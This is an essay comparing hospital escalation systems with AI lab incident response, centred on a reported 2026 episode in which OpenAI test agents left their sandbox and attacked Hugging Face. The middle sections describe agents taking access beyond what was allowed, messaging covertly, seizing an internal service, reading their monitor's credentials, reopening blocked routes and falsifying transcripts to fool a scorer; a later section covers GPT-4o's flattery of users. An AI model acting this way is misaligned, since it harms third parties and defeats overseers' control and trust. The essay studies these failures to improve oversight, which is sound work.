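Emergency calls were nearly three times as common in the hospitals with the new system, at 8.7 per 1,000 admissions compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was similar, at 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the new system and 5.86 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64).

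The trial also shows that staff often didn't use the system. Among patients who met the written calling criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%, even though the hospital had just spent four months teaching people about the criteria. Staff called for almost every patient whose heart stopped, but by then the emergency was obvious.

The result may mean that emergency teams do little good, or that the hospitals used them too rarely for a benefit to show. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* supports the second explanation. At the hospital it studied, staff had a year of preparation and made 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, more than five times the MERIT rate, and long-term mortality after surgery fell. This evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one hospital, where something else may have improved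 at the same time.

In MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell between the baseline and the study period across the two groups combined. Without a control group, the researchers might well have credited the emergency team with an improvement that was also happening elsewhere. The general fall also made it harder for the trial to detect a modest benefit.

### Why later reviews disagree

Cochrane's *Checklists and specialist teams to recognise and manage sick people in hospital* reviewed research on early warning scores and rapid response systems up to May 2020. It covered 11 studies in 282 hospitals, including four randomised trials. The trials suggested little or no difference in deaths, unplanned intensive care admissions, cardiac arrests or length of stay. The reviewers rated most of this evidence as low-certainty, so it does not rule out a benefit. They had moderate certainty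 in one trial's finding of no difference in the combined rate of deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned intensive care admissions.

AHRQ's reviewers were more hopeful. They thought rapid response systems may greatly reduce deaths in hospital and have an even larger effect on cardiac arrests among adults, though they too rated the evidence as weak. They looked for studies published from 2018 to mid-2023 with at least one American site, and found no eligible randomised trials. The reviews probably differ mostly because Cochrane drew its conclusions from randomised trials, while AHRQ relied on comparisons open to the error MERIT exposed.

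The randomised evidence deserves more weight on whether these systems save lives, but it is less informative about how well they could work when staff call reliably. AHRQ cites a 2009 study suggesting that a hospital needs a minimum number of calls per 1,000 admissions to see any benefit. That would explain MERIT's result, but supporters could use the same argument to excuse almost any failed trial, so it needs testing in a trial with a higher rate of calls.

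### Martha's Rule

All these systems depend on staff measuring a patient and believing what they find. Martha Mills, who was 13, died at King's College Hospital in London in 2021 after a bicycle handlebar injured her pancreas and she developed sepsis. Her mother had warned repeatedly that Martha was getting worse. An inquest found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier, according to *Martha’s Rule and the perioperative team* (Blackwood, 2026).

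Martha's Rule lets patients, families and carers in English hospitals call a number at any hour to request a review by a team that is not already treating the patient. Staff can use the same route if they think colleagues are failing to respond. Staff must also ask every inpatient at least once a day whether they feel better or worse, and act on the answer. All acute hospitals must have all three parts in place by 31 March 2027. The government announced in *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026) that maternity units would be included, and Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) gives March 2028 as the date for emergency departments.

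The latest figures, in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), cover 13,481 calls since September 2024. Families and carers made 72% of them. About a third of the calls (4,336) concerned an acutely deteriorating patient. Of those, 574 led to a move to intensive care, another specialist unit or a specialist's care, and 1,930 led to some other change in treatment. In the remaining 42% of these cases, the reviewing team gave advice but did not change the patient's care.

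Staff made far fewer calls than families did, but 60% of staff calls concerned acute deterioration, compared with 29% of calls from families and 20% from patients. Many of the other calls raised real problems, such as late medication or a failure to explain what was happening. An emergency route open to everyone will attract complaints that belong elsewhere, and hospitals have to sort them. The volume is still small, with 1,180 calls in March 2026 compared with about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month nationally, although many sites were still introducing the rule.

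From June 2025, hospitals also recorded whether the patient's early warning score would have triggered a review anyway. In 81% of the deterioration calls with an earlier score, the score would not have triggered one. Doctors then moved more than two-thirds of those patients or changed their treatment. Families may notice a change in someone's colour or behaviour before the vital signs shift, and *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* links avoidable deaths to delays in recognising such observations.

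Most patients with high scores should get a review by the ordinary route, so their families have no reason to call. The 81% is therefore not the share of deteriorating patients that the score misses. The figures also have no comparison group, and they record changes in treatment rather than lives saved. They do show that people raised concerns, without a numerical trigger, about well over a thousand patients whom doctors then decided to treat differently. That is a reason for labs to let staff and users raise an alarm even when every automated test looks normal.

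### Needless calls and premature procedures

Adding ways to call for help also adds false alarms. Pospíšil and colleagues report that, among patients with infections outside intensive care, NEWS flags about 71% of those who will need intensive care and about 45% of those who won't. If 100 of 1,000 such patients needed intensive care, NEWS would flag 71 of them and 405 of the others, so about six of every seven alarms would be false by that standard. Nurses who have answered many false alarms have some reason to take the next alarm less seriously, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

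The amount of work the calls create varies greatly between hospitals. *Designing a more efficient, effective and safe Medical Emergency Team (MET) service* reports 144 calls per 1,000 admissions at one hospital, where the daily average rose from 11.0 in 2012 to 14.5 in 2014. Every call takes doctors and nurses away from other patients, often in intensive care. AHRQ looked for evidence that this harms those patients and found too little to tell whether it does.

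Needless calls are hard to count, because a low transfer rate does not by itself show that staff call too often. *Successful implementation of a medical emergency team* describes 5,763 calls at a teaching hospital over about two years. The hospital classed only 0.6% of them as false alarms, yet 81.5% of the patients stayed on the same ward and only 1.9% went to critical care. Some of those who stayed may have needed nothing, while others stayed because the team treated them in time. In *Performance of the efferent limb of a rapid response system*, Sørensen and Petersen (2015) found that 32% of calls at a Danish hospital ended in a transfer to intensive care, after excluding patients whose treatment already had limits. The Danish staff may have called only for sicker patients, or the two hospitals may have had different rules about who gets an intensive care bed.

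A needless operation injures the patient, whereas a needless call only takes up some staff time. A cut into the neck can bleed heavily, tear the back wall of the windpipe or miss the windpipe, and the patient faces those risks unnecessarily if a face mask would have worked. A caesarean four minutes into a cardiac arrest leaves a woman with a major wound, even if her heart would have restarted a minute later without it, and her baby may be very premature.

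Operations done too early are much harder to count than operations done too late. Once doctors have operated, nobody can find out whether one more attempt would have succeeded, and a patient who survives with a scar is less likely to be the subject of an inquest than one who dies. Einav and colleagues judged that the caesarean had not harmed the mother in any of the cases they reviewed, but those women were in cardiac arrest, so an operation could hardly have made their condition worse.

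That result therefore supports early action only where waiting is nearly always fatal. Waiting is less dangerous for a patient who can still get oxygen through a mask, which is why the airway guidelines put Plans B and C before the scalpel. The same distinction applies to rapid response systems, whose trigger can be sensitive because it summons people to look at the patient without committing them to a dangerous treatment.

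### What a written trigger does on its own

Most studies of early warning scores test the score and the emergency team together, so they can't separate the effect of the trigger. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of digital warning tools, describes one randomised trial that came closer to doing so. Bailey and colleagues (2013) studied 19,116 patients at an American hospital. A computer identified patients who crossed a danger threshold and, for one of the two groups, immediately alerted the nurse manager. The alerts were highly specific, meaning they rarely went off for patients who would be fine. Even so, patients whose alerts reached the manager were just as likely to die or go to intensive care as those whose alerts did not.

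In that trial, an accurate trigger delivered promptly to a person in charge made no measurable difference. We can't tell from the trial whether staff responded too weakly or whether no available treatment would have changed the outcome. The weak point in MERIT is clearer, because staff often made no call at all. The four-minute rule has an even simpler trigger, and doctors still usually fail to meet it.

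On this evidence, a hospital that only writes down a trigger should expect little improvement. It has a better chance if it also requires a team to come, lets staff call that team without permission and spends a long time preparing, but the support for that combination comes mostly from weaker studies. Madden and Dua, in *DAS 2025 Education Package*, argue that guidelines improve safety only once they become routine behaviour. They designed the Society's training materials, so they can be expected to favour training. But Elaine Bromiley's case supports their point, because her doctors had a guideline and still did not attempt a surgical airway.

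## The warnings missed before the Hugging Face breach

About six weeks before OpenAI's models left their test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI staff saw models behave similarly. They saw it again in late June and early July, and each time the work continued or soon restarted.

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so it ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its public products. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The research model had no customers, so nobody outside the company could complain about it and there was no service to roll back. OpenAI could only stop the tests or the training, or lock away the weights. Rules written for released models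 can miss a case like this. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the research model.

Nearly everything outsiders know about the decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company published both on August 26. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that no law required it to give this much detail. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the models did, mostly between July 7 and July 13. The earlier incidents and OpenAI's response process were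 outside the researchers' remit, and there is no independent account of why staff decided as they did.

### Late May: one team notices

During training runs in May, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. By May 26, some had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the service to exchange messages, as well as some of the internet access. OpenAI has not said which team it was, whom it told, or whether anyone suggested stopping the runs.

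The behaviour may have looked harmless. In the first message, on May 12, an agent asked others for a file that was missing from a task. Models also cheat often in training, so a trigger covering every kind of cheating would have gone off constantly. OpenAI writes that most of this cheating is finding answers on public websites or in old versions of a program, and that it is hard to say where a clever shortcut becomes a cheat.

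A narrower trigger would have worked better. If the team had been required to tell a duty officer whenever a model reached the internet from a closed task, someone outside the team would have known in May. Halting a training run on this evidence would have been a harder choice, since it would have idled expensive hardware over something that had hurt nobody. But reporting it would have taken almost no effort, and the people who made the decision in July didn't have this information.

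Months before the breach, two employees had also raised a broader concern with top executives, that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say the company took no extra precautions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). An ordinary trigger would not have helped them, because they were reporting a gap in monitoring and not a particular event.

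### June 27: the run continues

On June 27 a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network via the shared service. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

This decision is the hardest to defend because the responders had worked out much of what was happening, though they may not have known how far it had gone. Agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service the day before, but OpenAI mentions evidence of this only in its account of July 5.

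OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. ExploitGym asks models to hack, so the responders may have thought signs of hacking were innocent and considered the alert resolved once they knew which test the activity came from. Fear of a drastic step is a poor explanation, because stopping would have interrupted one test, which OpenAI could have repeated later.

OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts would probably have changed the outcome. The alert was correct, but a tired responder might still have recorded it as a false positive because it came from a known test. A trigger that named a specific behaviour, such as agents in separate runs exchanging messages, would have made that mistake less likely. The run would then have stopped two weeks before the breach. The breach might still have happened, because OpenAI did stop its tests eight days later and then restarted them.

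### July 5: a repair and a restart

The agents used the shared service so heavily that it failed late on July 4. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. On July 8 agents reached the internet again by another route and set up a new message board.

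The leaders handling the incident knew that agents had broken into an internal service. According to OpenAI, they did not know about the message board, though the team in May and the responders in June had both seen it, or understand why communication between the agents mattered. They therefore treated the incident as a software fault and repaired it. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect.

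The repair could not change what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board existed, and later found that the training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents. This probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea of a new message board. Someone could have discovered this effect of the training in July only by asking why so many separate agents were behaving alike, a question for researchers who study model behaviour as well as for security staff.

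A long wait before restarting the tests could have held up a product, because OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. The tests had already stopped, so a trigger for stopping would have added nothing, but a rule for restarting might have helped. Such a rule could have required whoever approved the restart to collect every earlier report about the same agents. The leaders would then have seen the observations from May and June. They might still have gone ahead, since the responders on June 27 had known about the message board and let the run continue.

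### July 16 to July 19: two companies investigate

The Hugging Face breach lasted from July 11 to 13. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's staff detected and contained the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it. On July 16, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement.

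OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into one of the company's own internal services, and Hugging Face had since written that the attacker seemed to be using software built for security research. OpenAI did not connect these two facts until July 20. The link was less obvious at the time because Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using a publicly available model or a commercial one with its safeguards defeated.

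A lab could require staff to check its own running agents whenever another organisation reports an attack by AI. At OpenAI, such a check might have found the problem two or three days sooner. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but OpenAI could still have prevented what happened next on its own network.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of internal credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The agents read the secrets at 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline. If staff had received the alert immediately and followed the later 30-minute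 rule, they would have paused the runs about two hours before that.

June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, and so did most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI does not say whether thin staffing affected its decisions. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

### July 20 to July 29: the stops widen

On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed it had found the same credentials in its own investigation. The emergency was now beyond reasonable doubt, but OpenAI still took more than a week to stop everything connected with the research model.

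| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| July 20 | All ExploitGym tests, including new ones, and outside network access for research sandboxes |
| July 23 | All reported work with the research model's family, whose weights staff also locked down |
| July 25 | All training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | One more version from the same family, which was still in light use |

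Each stop was broader than the one before or caught something the earlier one had missed. OpenAI does not explain the time between stops. Staff may have widened the stops as they learned more, or they may have started with the least disruptive one and hoped it would be enough. The version they found on July 29 also points to a practical problem, because staff cannot shut down a copy they don't know is running.

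A written ladder could have shortened the first part of this delay. It might have required a halt to all use of a model once that model was confirmed to have accessed another company's systems. The duty officer could then have ordered on July 20 the halt that OpenAI completed on July 29. To find the missing copy, staff would still have needed an up-to-date list of every place the model was running.

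In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". The training pause that followed was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). Stopping one test in June would have disrupted research much less, though nobody on call that day could have known what would happen if the test continued.

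### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's two accounts differ on how much the company was at fault. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It admitted a failure only in the shorter account, published the same day, where it wrote that the signals "should have" done so and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. OpenAI had legal reasons to choose its words carefully, since Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena that week.

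OpenAI's planned reforms match the failures fairly closely. The company is writing triggers, graded by severity, for behaviour such as trying to get past a boundary or coordinating with agents in other runs, both of which staff saw in May. A single response process will cover employee reports as well as automated alerts, and will specify which safety and security teams must take part. OpenAI also plans to decide who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

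Other changes are meant to help OpenAI stop tests faster. Monitoring models now read agents' reasoning and actions in many more tests, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI is also building tools that can find and halt every test of a given kind across the company, and a mechanism that ends a test if on-call staff do not answer.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitors after the breach to catch this kind of behaviour, so the estimate may be too favourable. An early page also helps only if someone responds in time, and in the September incident the response came late despite the 30-minute rule.

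Faster tools may also catch an action too late. OpenAI's guide for developers warns that an agent may have finished an action before monitoring flags it, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action. If an agent has already copied a password, someone still has to change it.

### How far the medical comparison holds

The decisions at OpenAI resemble the failed airway cases in three ways. On July 5, the leaders settled on a narrow reading of the problem, like the doctors who overlooked the kinked tube. Knowledge was also split between the people in charge and other staff. In Elaine Bromiley's operating theatre, nurses prepared for steps that the consultants never took, and at OpenAI, two groups of staff had seen a message board that the leaders did not know about. Finally, partial fixes gave false reassurance when Bromiley's condition briefly stabilised and OpenAI's rebuilt service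 stayed secure for about two days.

However, unlike clinicians with a patient in front of them, OpenAI's staff were looking at log entries from a test. The people in danger worked at another company, Hugging Face, and did not know they were at risk. Hugging Face's staff were the first to notice the harm. OpenAI also had no agreed measurement for distinguishing a resourceful model from one that was out of control.

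A CICO emergency lasts minutes, whereas OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting and the breach. That was plenty of time to call in other experts, but also enough for shifts to change and for each group to deal with its own part of the problem and move on. In this respect the incident was more like a patient slowly getting worse on a hospital ward. An early warning score for agents could add up forbidden internet access, unauthorised messages and a takeover of an internal service, even if different teams had reported them. A high score could first summon a team to investigate, as in a rapid response system, though the MERIT trial suggests that people may not make the call.

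Events moved much faster once the agents had access, as on July 19. A lab may therefore need a deadline of days for interpreting a pattern of odd behaviour and a deadline of minutes for stopping an intrusion in progress.

Hindsight affects both kinds of case. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its staff investigated and correctly dismissed that summer. Without that number, nobody can tell how many harmless tests a stricter trigger would have interrupted. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, but a list of known breaches doesn't show how many alerts were correctly dismissed.

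The largest difference from an anaesthetic emergency is that AI agents can work against efforts to stop them. OpenAI's agents found a new route after staff closed the old one, and they obtained credentials for the tool that was monitoring them. Wijk and colleagues also found small parts that agents had falsified in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers checked. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people, and OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors read. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join, but Platformer reports that the investigators found only three to six that even considered alerting a human, and none did. A lab that waits may find that the agents have changed the evidence it needs to decide, whereas an anaesthetist who waits has less oxygen to work with but can still trust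 the monitor.

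## The responses available to a lab, in order of severity

In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to go from stopping one kind of test to stopping every version of the model behind the Hugging Face breach. A lab could save time during an incident by listing beforehand what its staff could stop and what the consequences would be.

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues listed 20 measures, which they called deployment corrections, in five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its functions, restrictions on its permitted uses, and shutdown. They meant the list as a toolbox from which a lab would combine measures to suit the threat. For example, a lab might filter answers to keep biological designs from spreading, or cap a model's output to slow the production of misinformation. They also suggested using mild measures readily and saving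 shutdown for strong evidence, which comes close to an escalation ladder.

The 2023 list mainly covers customers misusing a released model. Its 20 measures do not include a training halt, although a company in one of the accompanying invented scenarios cancels planned training runs. Later proposals deal more with models that escape human control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) advised developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures. It found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Chinese standards committee issued emergency guidelines in September 2025 that define four levels of severity.

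Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposed two kinds of response. If AI systems get out of control by accident, automatic circuit breakers should stop them, as a stock exchange halts trading, and people should be able to reset the breakers quickly. If a model is deliberately working against the people in charge, they should escalate through planned steps and authorise each one. The most drastic steps, such as cutting off power to a region, are beyond a lab's authority. Staff may also not know at first which kind of incident they have. On July 5 OpenAI's leaders mistook a break-in by agents for a software fault. A lab would probably be safer choosing its first response by what the model can still reach, since staff can check that faster than the model's intentions.

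In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) listed tested playbooks as work still to be done. They would cover when to revoke access, roll back a model or freeze fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to a particular task).

| Response | Time to take effect | Who bears the cost | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Minutes to start, longer to learn anything | Staff, and users who lose some privacy | Easy |
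| Usage limits | Minutes | Heavy users and their customers | Easy |
| Removing a tool or function | Minutes to hours | Users whose work depends on it | Easy |
| Restriction to vetted users | Hours if a list exists, otherwise days | Everyone who is not on the list | Easy, but vetting more people is slow |
| Rollback | About 24 hours for GPT-4o in 2025 | Customers who built on the new version | Fairly easy if the lab keeps both versions |
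| Full withdrawal | Minutes to hours | All users and the people they serve | Technically easy, but customers may have left |
| Training halt | Under a minute for one job, days to find every copy | The lab first, its customers later | Easy from a checkpoint, though the time is lost |
| Locking away the weights | Hours to days | Researchers and products that use the model | Easy, unless the lab deletes them |

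Apart from the figures for rollback and training halts, these times are rough estimates, and they assume that the lab has already built the controls. The order is also approximate, because the responses burden different people. A training halt may be worse for the lab than a withdrawal, but it doesn't interrupt service for any customer.

A lab should also be free to skip rungs. Anaesthetists work through Plans A to D in order because each earlier plan might still deliver oxygen at less risk. If a lab had to try a filter, a usage limit and the removal of a tool before it could roll back a model, its own rules would make it keep trying milder responses even when they were failing, an error known as fixation.

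### Measures that keep the model in service

Under closer monitoring, staff log more of what the model does, read a larger share of the logs and repeat old tests. This stops nothing by itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that monitoring is sometimes better than acting, because an attacker who doesn't know that the lab has noticed may reveal who they are and what they want. But the lab risks using monitoring to put off a decision.

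Closer monitoring can also be slow. In early August 2025, users began telling Anthropic that its Claude models were giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, and the company opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent. It then found three separate bugs. There is less time to respond when the model is acting as an agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied methods from other safety-critical industries to a typical lab's published controls, and one concern it raised was whether monitoring that runs 30 minutes behind can keep up with how fast agents act. Closer monitoring therefore suits odd behavior that could do little harm in the meantime, and it needs a deadline by which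 staff either escalate or record why they did not.

Usage limits slow down harm that depends on volume, such as mass phishing or automated break-ins. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company lets customers send its model many more requests per hour. This makes agents built on the model practical, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, then takes several months to identify the culprits and add other controls. A limit doesn't prevent harm that requires only one answer from the model. It also works badly if the lab can't tell that 50 accounts belong to the same person, so the lab needs a way to check identities beforehand.

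Removing a model's tools stops it from browsing the web, running code or changing files, but it can still answer questions. For an agent, this may prevent most of the damage with fairly little disruption. The lab needs a separate switch for each tool, preferably one that works even if the model ignores its instructions. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of controls on models in service, suggests that controls outside the model may be more resilient than ones that depend on it. A dangerous skill is harder to remove than a tool. A lab can filter out some answers or retrain the model to refuse, but O'Brien and colleagues note that such retraining steers the model away from dangerous answers without erasing its ability to produce them.

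Restricting a model to vetted users keeps it available to customers such as hospitals and power companies while shutting out anonymous ones. The lab has to know which customers to keep before the emergency. The restriction helps when the danger comes from users, but it can't make a faulty model safe. Two of the 2023 scenarios show where it fails. In one, the company considers keeping its vetted customers but withdraws the model from everyone, because the attackers could probably hack into the vetted accounts. In the other, the model itself is hijacking users' requests to gain computing power. An automatic rule shuts out everyone except vetted users, who still receive corrupted answers to about 15% of their requests.

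### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

A rollback removes everything new in a version, including faults that nobody understands yet, so staff can order one without first diagnosing the problem. The best-documented case is OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The company published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 (VentureBeat, 2025) and a longer one on May 2.

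In its short account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback from users. According to the longer account, the update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so training on their ratings probably made the problem worse.

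Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the testers who tried this update didn't explicitly report it. Some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and did not stop this one. OpenAI had thought the change too subtle to announce, but later called the release "the wrong call".

The product had 500 million weekly users, and some of them had the flattering version for about five days before the rollback finished. OpenAI rewrote the system prompt, which softened the behaviour for the last day or two, and started the rollback the day after that change. A quick partial fix like this makes sense when a rollback is slow, as long as staff start the rollback at the same time.

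Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block a launch over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was rough measurements or testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. These changes should make another bad release less likely, but none of them sets a condition for rolling back a bad version once it is out.

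### What a rollback needs

To roll a model back, a lab must have kept the old weights, system prompt and safety filters, along with software that can still run the old model. It also needs enough spare hardware to run both versions while it moves users across. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, asked companies whether they had a tested ability to roll a model back worldwide within 12 hours. Zhipu AI, a Chinese lab, and Elon Musk's xAI said that they did and had tested it within the past year. OpenAI did not choose that answer and cited its GPT-4o rollback, which had taken about 24 hours.

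A rollback can also destroy evidence. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early proposal published for criticism, would make preserving evidence the top priority for the first six hours. But a lab could not responsibly leave a dangerous model running that long just to collect records. If the lab saves logs and copies automatically, it can roll back without waiting.

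Customers are harder to prepare, because a company that builds on one version adjusts its instructions and software to that version's quirks, and its product may break when the version changes. Providers normally warn customers before retiring a model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found that the notice they promise for generally available models ranges from none to six months. In October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, less than it had promised in its policy, without stating a reason. The policy allows shorter notice for safety reasons. A lab needs such an exception because a rollback may leave customers only hours to adjust.

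O'Brien and colleagues recommended similar exceptions in contracts that guarantee customers a working service. Without them, a lab could face penalties for every day it keeps a dangerous model offline. They also wanted labs and customers in safety-critical fields to agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a person. Formal procedures are still patchy. *Beyond Training* looked for documented ways to slow down access, suspend a customer, retire a version and shut down a whole platform, and found four vendors that offered some of these.

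The old version may have the same fault as the new one, especially if the fault comes from shared data or training methods. In the scenario about the model that hijacks requests, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked for the same behaviour. GPT-4o may be a mild real example. OpenAI's rollback restored a version with "more balanced" behaviour, but in August 2025 the company wrote that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Willison (2025) quotes the statement in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, but it does not specify which version of GPT-4o had the problem. A lab can guard against this by giving the old version the same test that the new one failed, ideally before the rollback reaches everyone.

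### Withdrawing a model that people depend on

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without notice. One aim of GPT-5 was to spare users from choosing between confusingly named models, and the removal was not a response to an emergency. The withdrawal was partial, because companies could still use the old models through the API.

*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that many users were upset and some cancelled their subscriptions. Willison quotes one user who had relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and "emotional nuance", and found GPT-5 too different. The day after GPT-5 launched, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12 all paying users had it again by default. Altman pledged "plenty of notice" if the company ever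 removed it, according to VentureBeat.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that newer models had more of the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* how some of them tried to recreate the model.

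Customers who build software on a model can usually cope with its withdrawal if they get a warning and a replacement. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the "Keep4o" campaign, argues that people who talk to a model every day depend on it differently. It cites Banks (2024) on the closure of Soulmate AI, a companion chatbot whose users saw the loss as anything from a technical deletion to a death.

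OpenAI's April rollback removed a version that was only a few days old, and the company stuck with it. When it removed a model in August that people had used for more than a year, it backed down within a day. Dependence probably explains much of the difference, as O'Brien and colleagues had predicted, but the April rollback also gave users back a model they liked, whereas in August they lost one. OpenAI gave no safety reason in August, and it might have held out longer if it had. Some users might still have preferred to keep the model despite the risk. Those who were emotionally dependent on GPT-4o had the most to gain from a safer model, but suddenly losing GPT-4o could also hurt them most, a problem that Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, raised at the time.

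A full withdrawal for safety would have to close the API as well. It is the right response when the danger is severe and the lab can't trust an older version either. The shutdown can be quick. In June 2026 the White House gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to take down its newest AI, according to a New York Times story summarised in oracore.dev's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis*. Helping customers takes longer. O'Brien and colleagues advised labs to keep records of which customers run critical services, so that staff can call them first. They said an email or a public notice may be enough for individual subscribers.

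### Halting training and locking away the weights

A training halt addresses a danger in unreleased models, as in OpenAI's two halts of 2026. Staff need a current list of every running job and every model derived from the suspect one, and a way to stop them that agents can't access. They should also have a backup in case the software fails. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests keeping large training runs in one or a few known data centres, with a direct line to the operator, who can physically shut down the hardware at the lab's request.

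Halting a run does not undo what the model has learned. To remove an unwanted behavior by rolling back, the lab has to restart from a checkpoint saved before the behavior appeared, and it may not know when that was. Saving checkpoints often helps only if someone tests them.

Locking away the weights means moving them to storage where no single person can copy or run them. This stops research and internal use as well as public use, and makes theft harder. OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model's family on July 23, 2026. The lab can still unlock the weights to investigate what went wrong or to build tests for the same fault in other models. Deleting the weights permanently removes that option, so it makes sense mainly when the risk of theft or misuse outweighs anything the lab could learn. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy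 that allows deletion "as a last resort", and criticizes the policy for not specifying what would trigger a pause or a withdrawal.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that a lab has deleted a model. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that American orders to destroy an algorithm have depended on the company's own sworn statement that it complied. Staff can copy weights quickly, and further training can make a copy hard to recognise. The lab itself can't easily confirm that it has deleted every copy unless it has recorded each one from the start.

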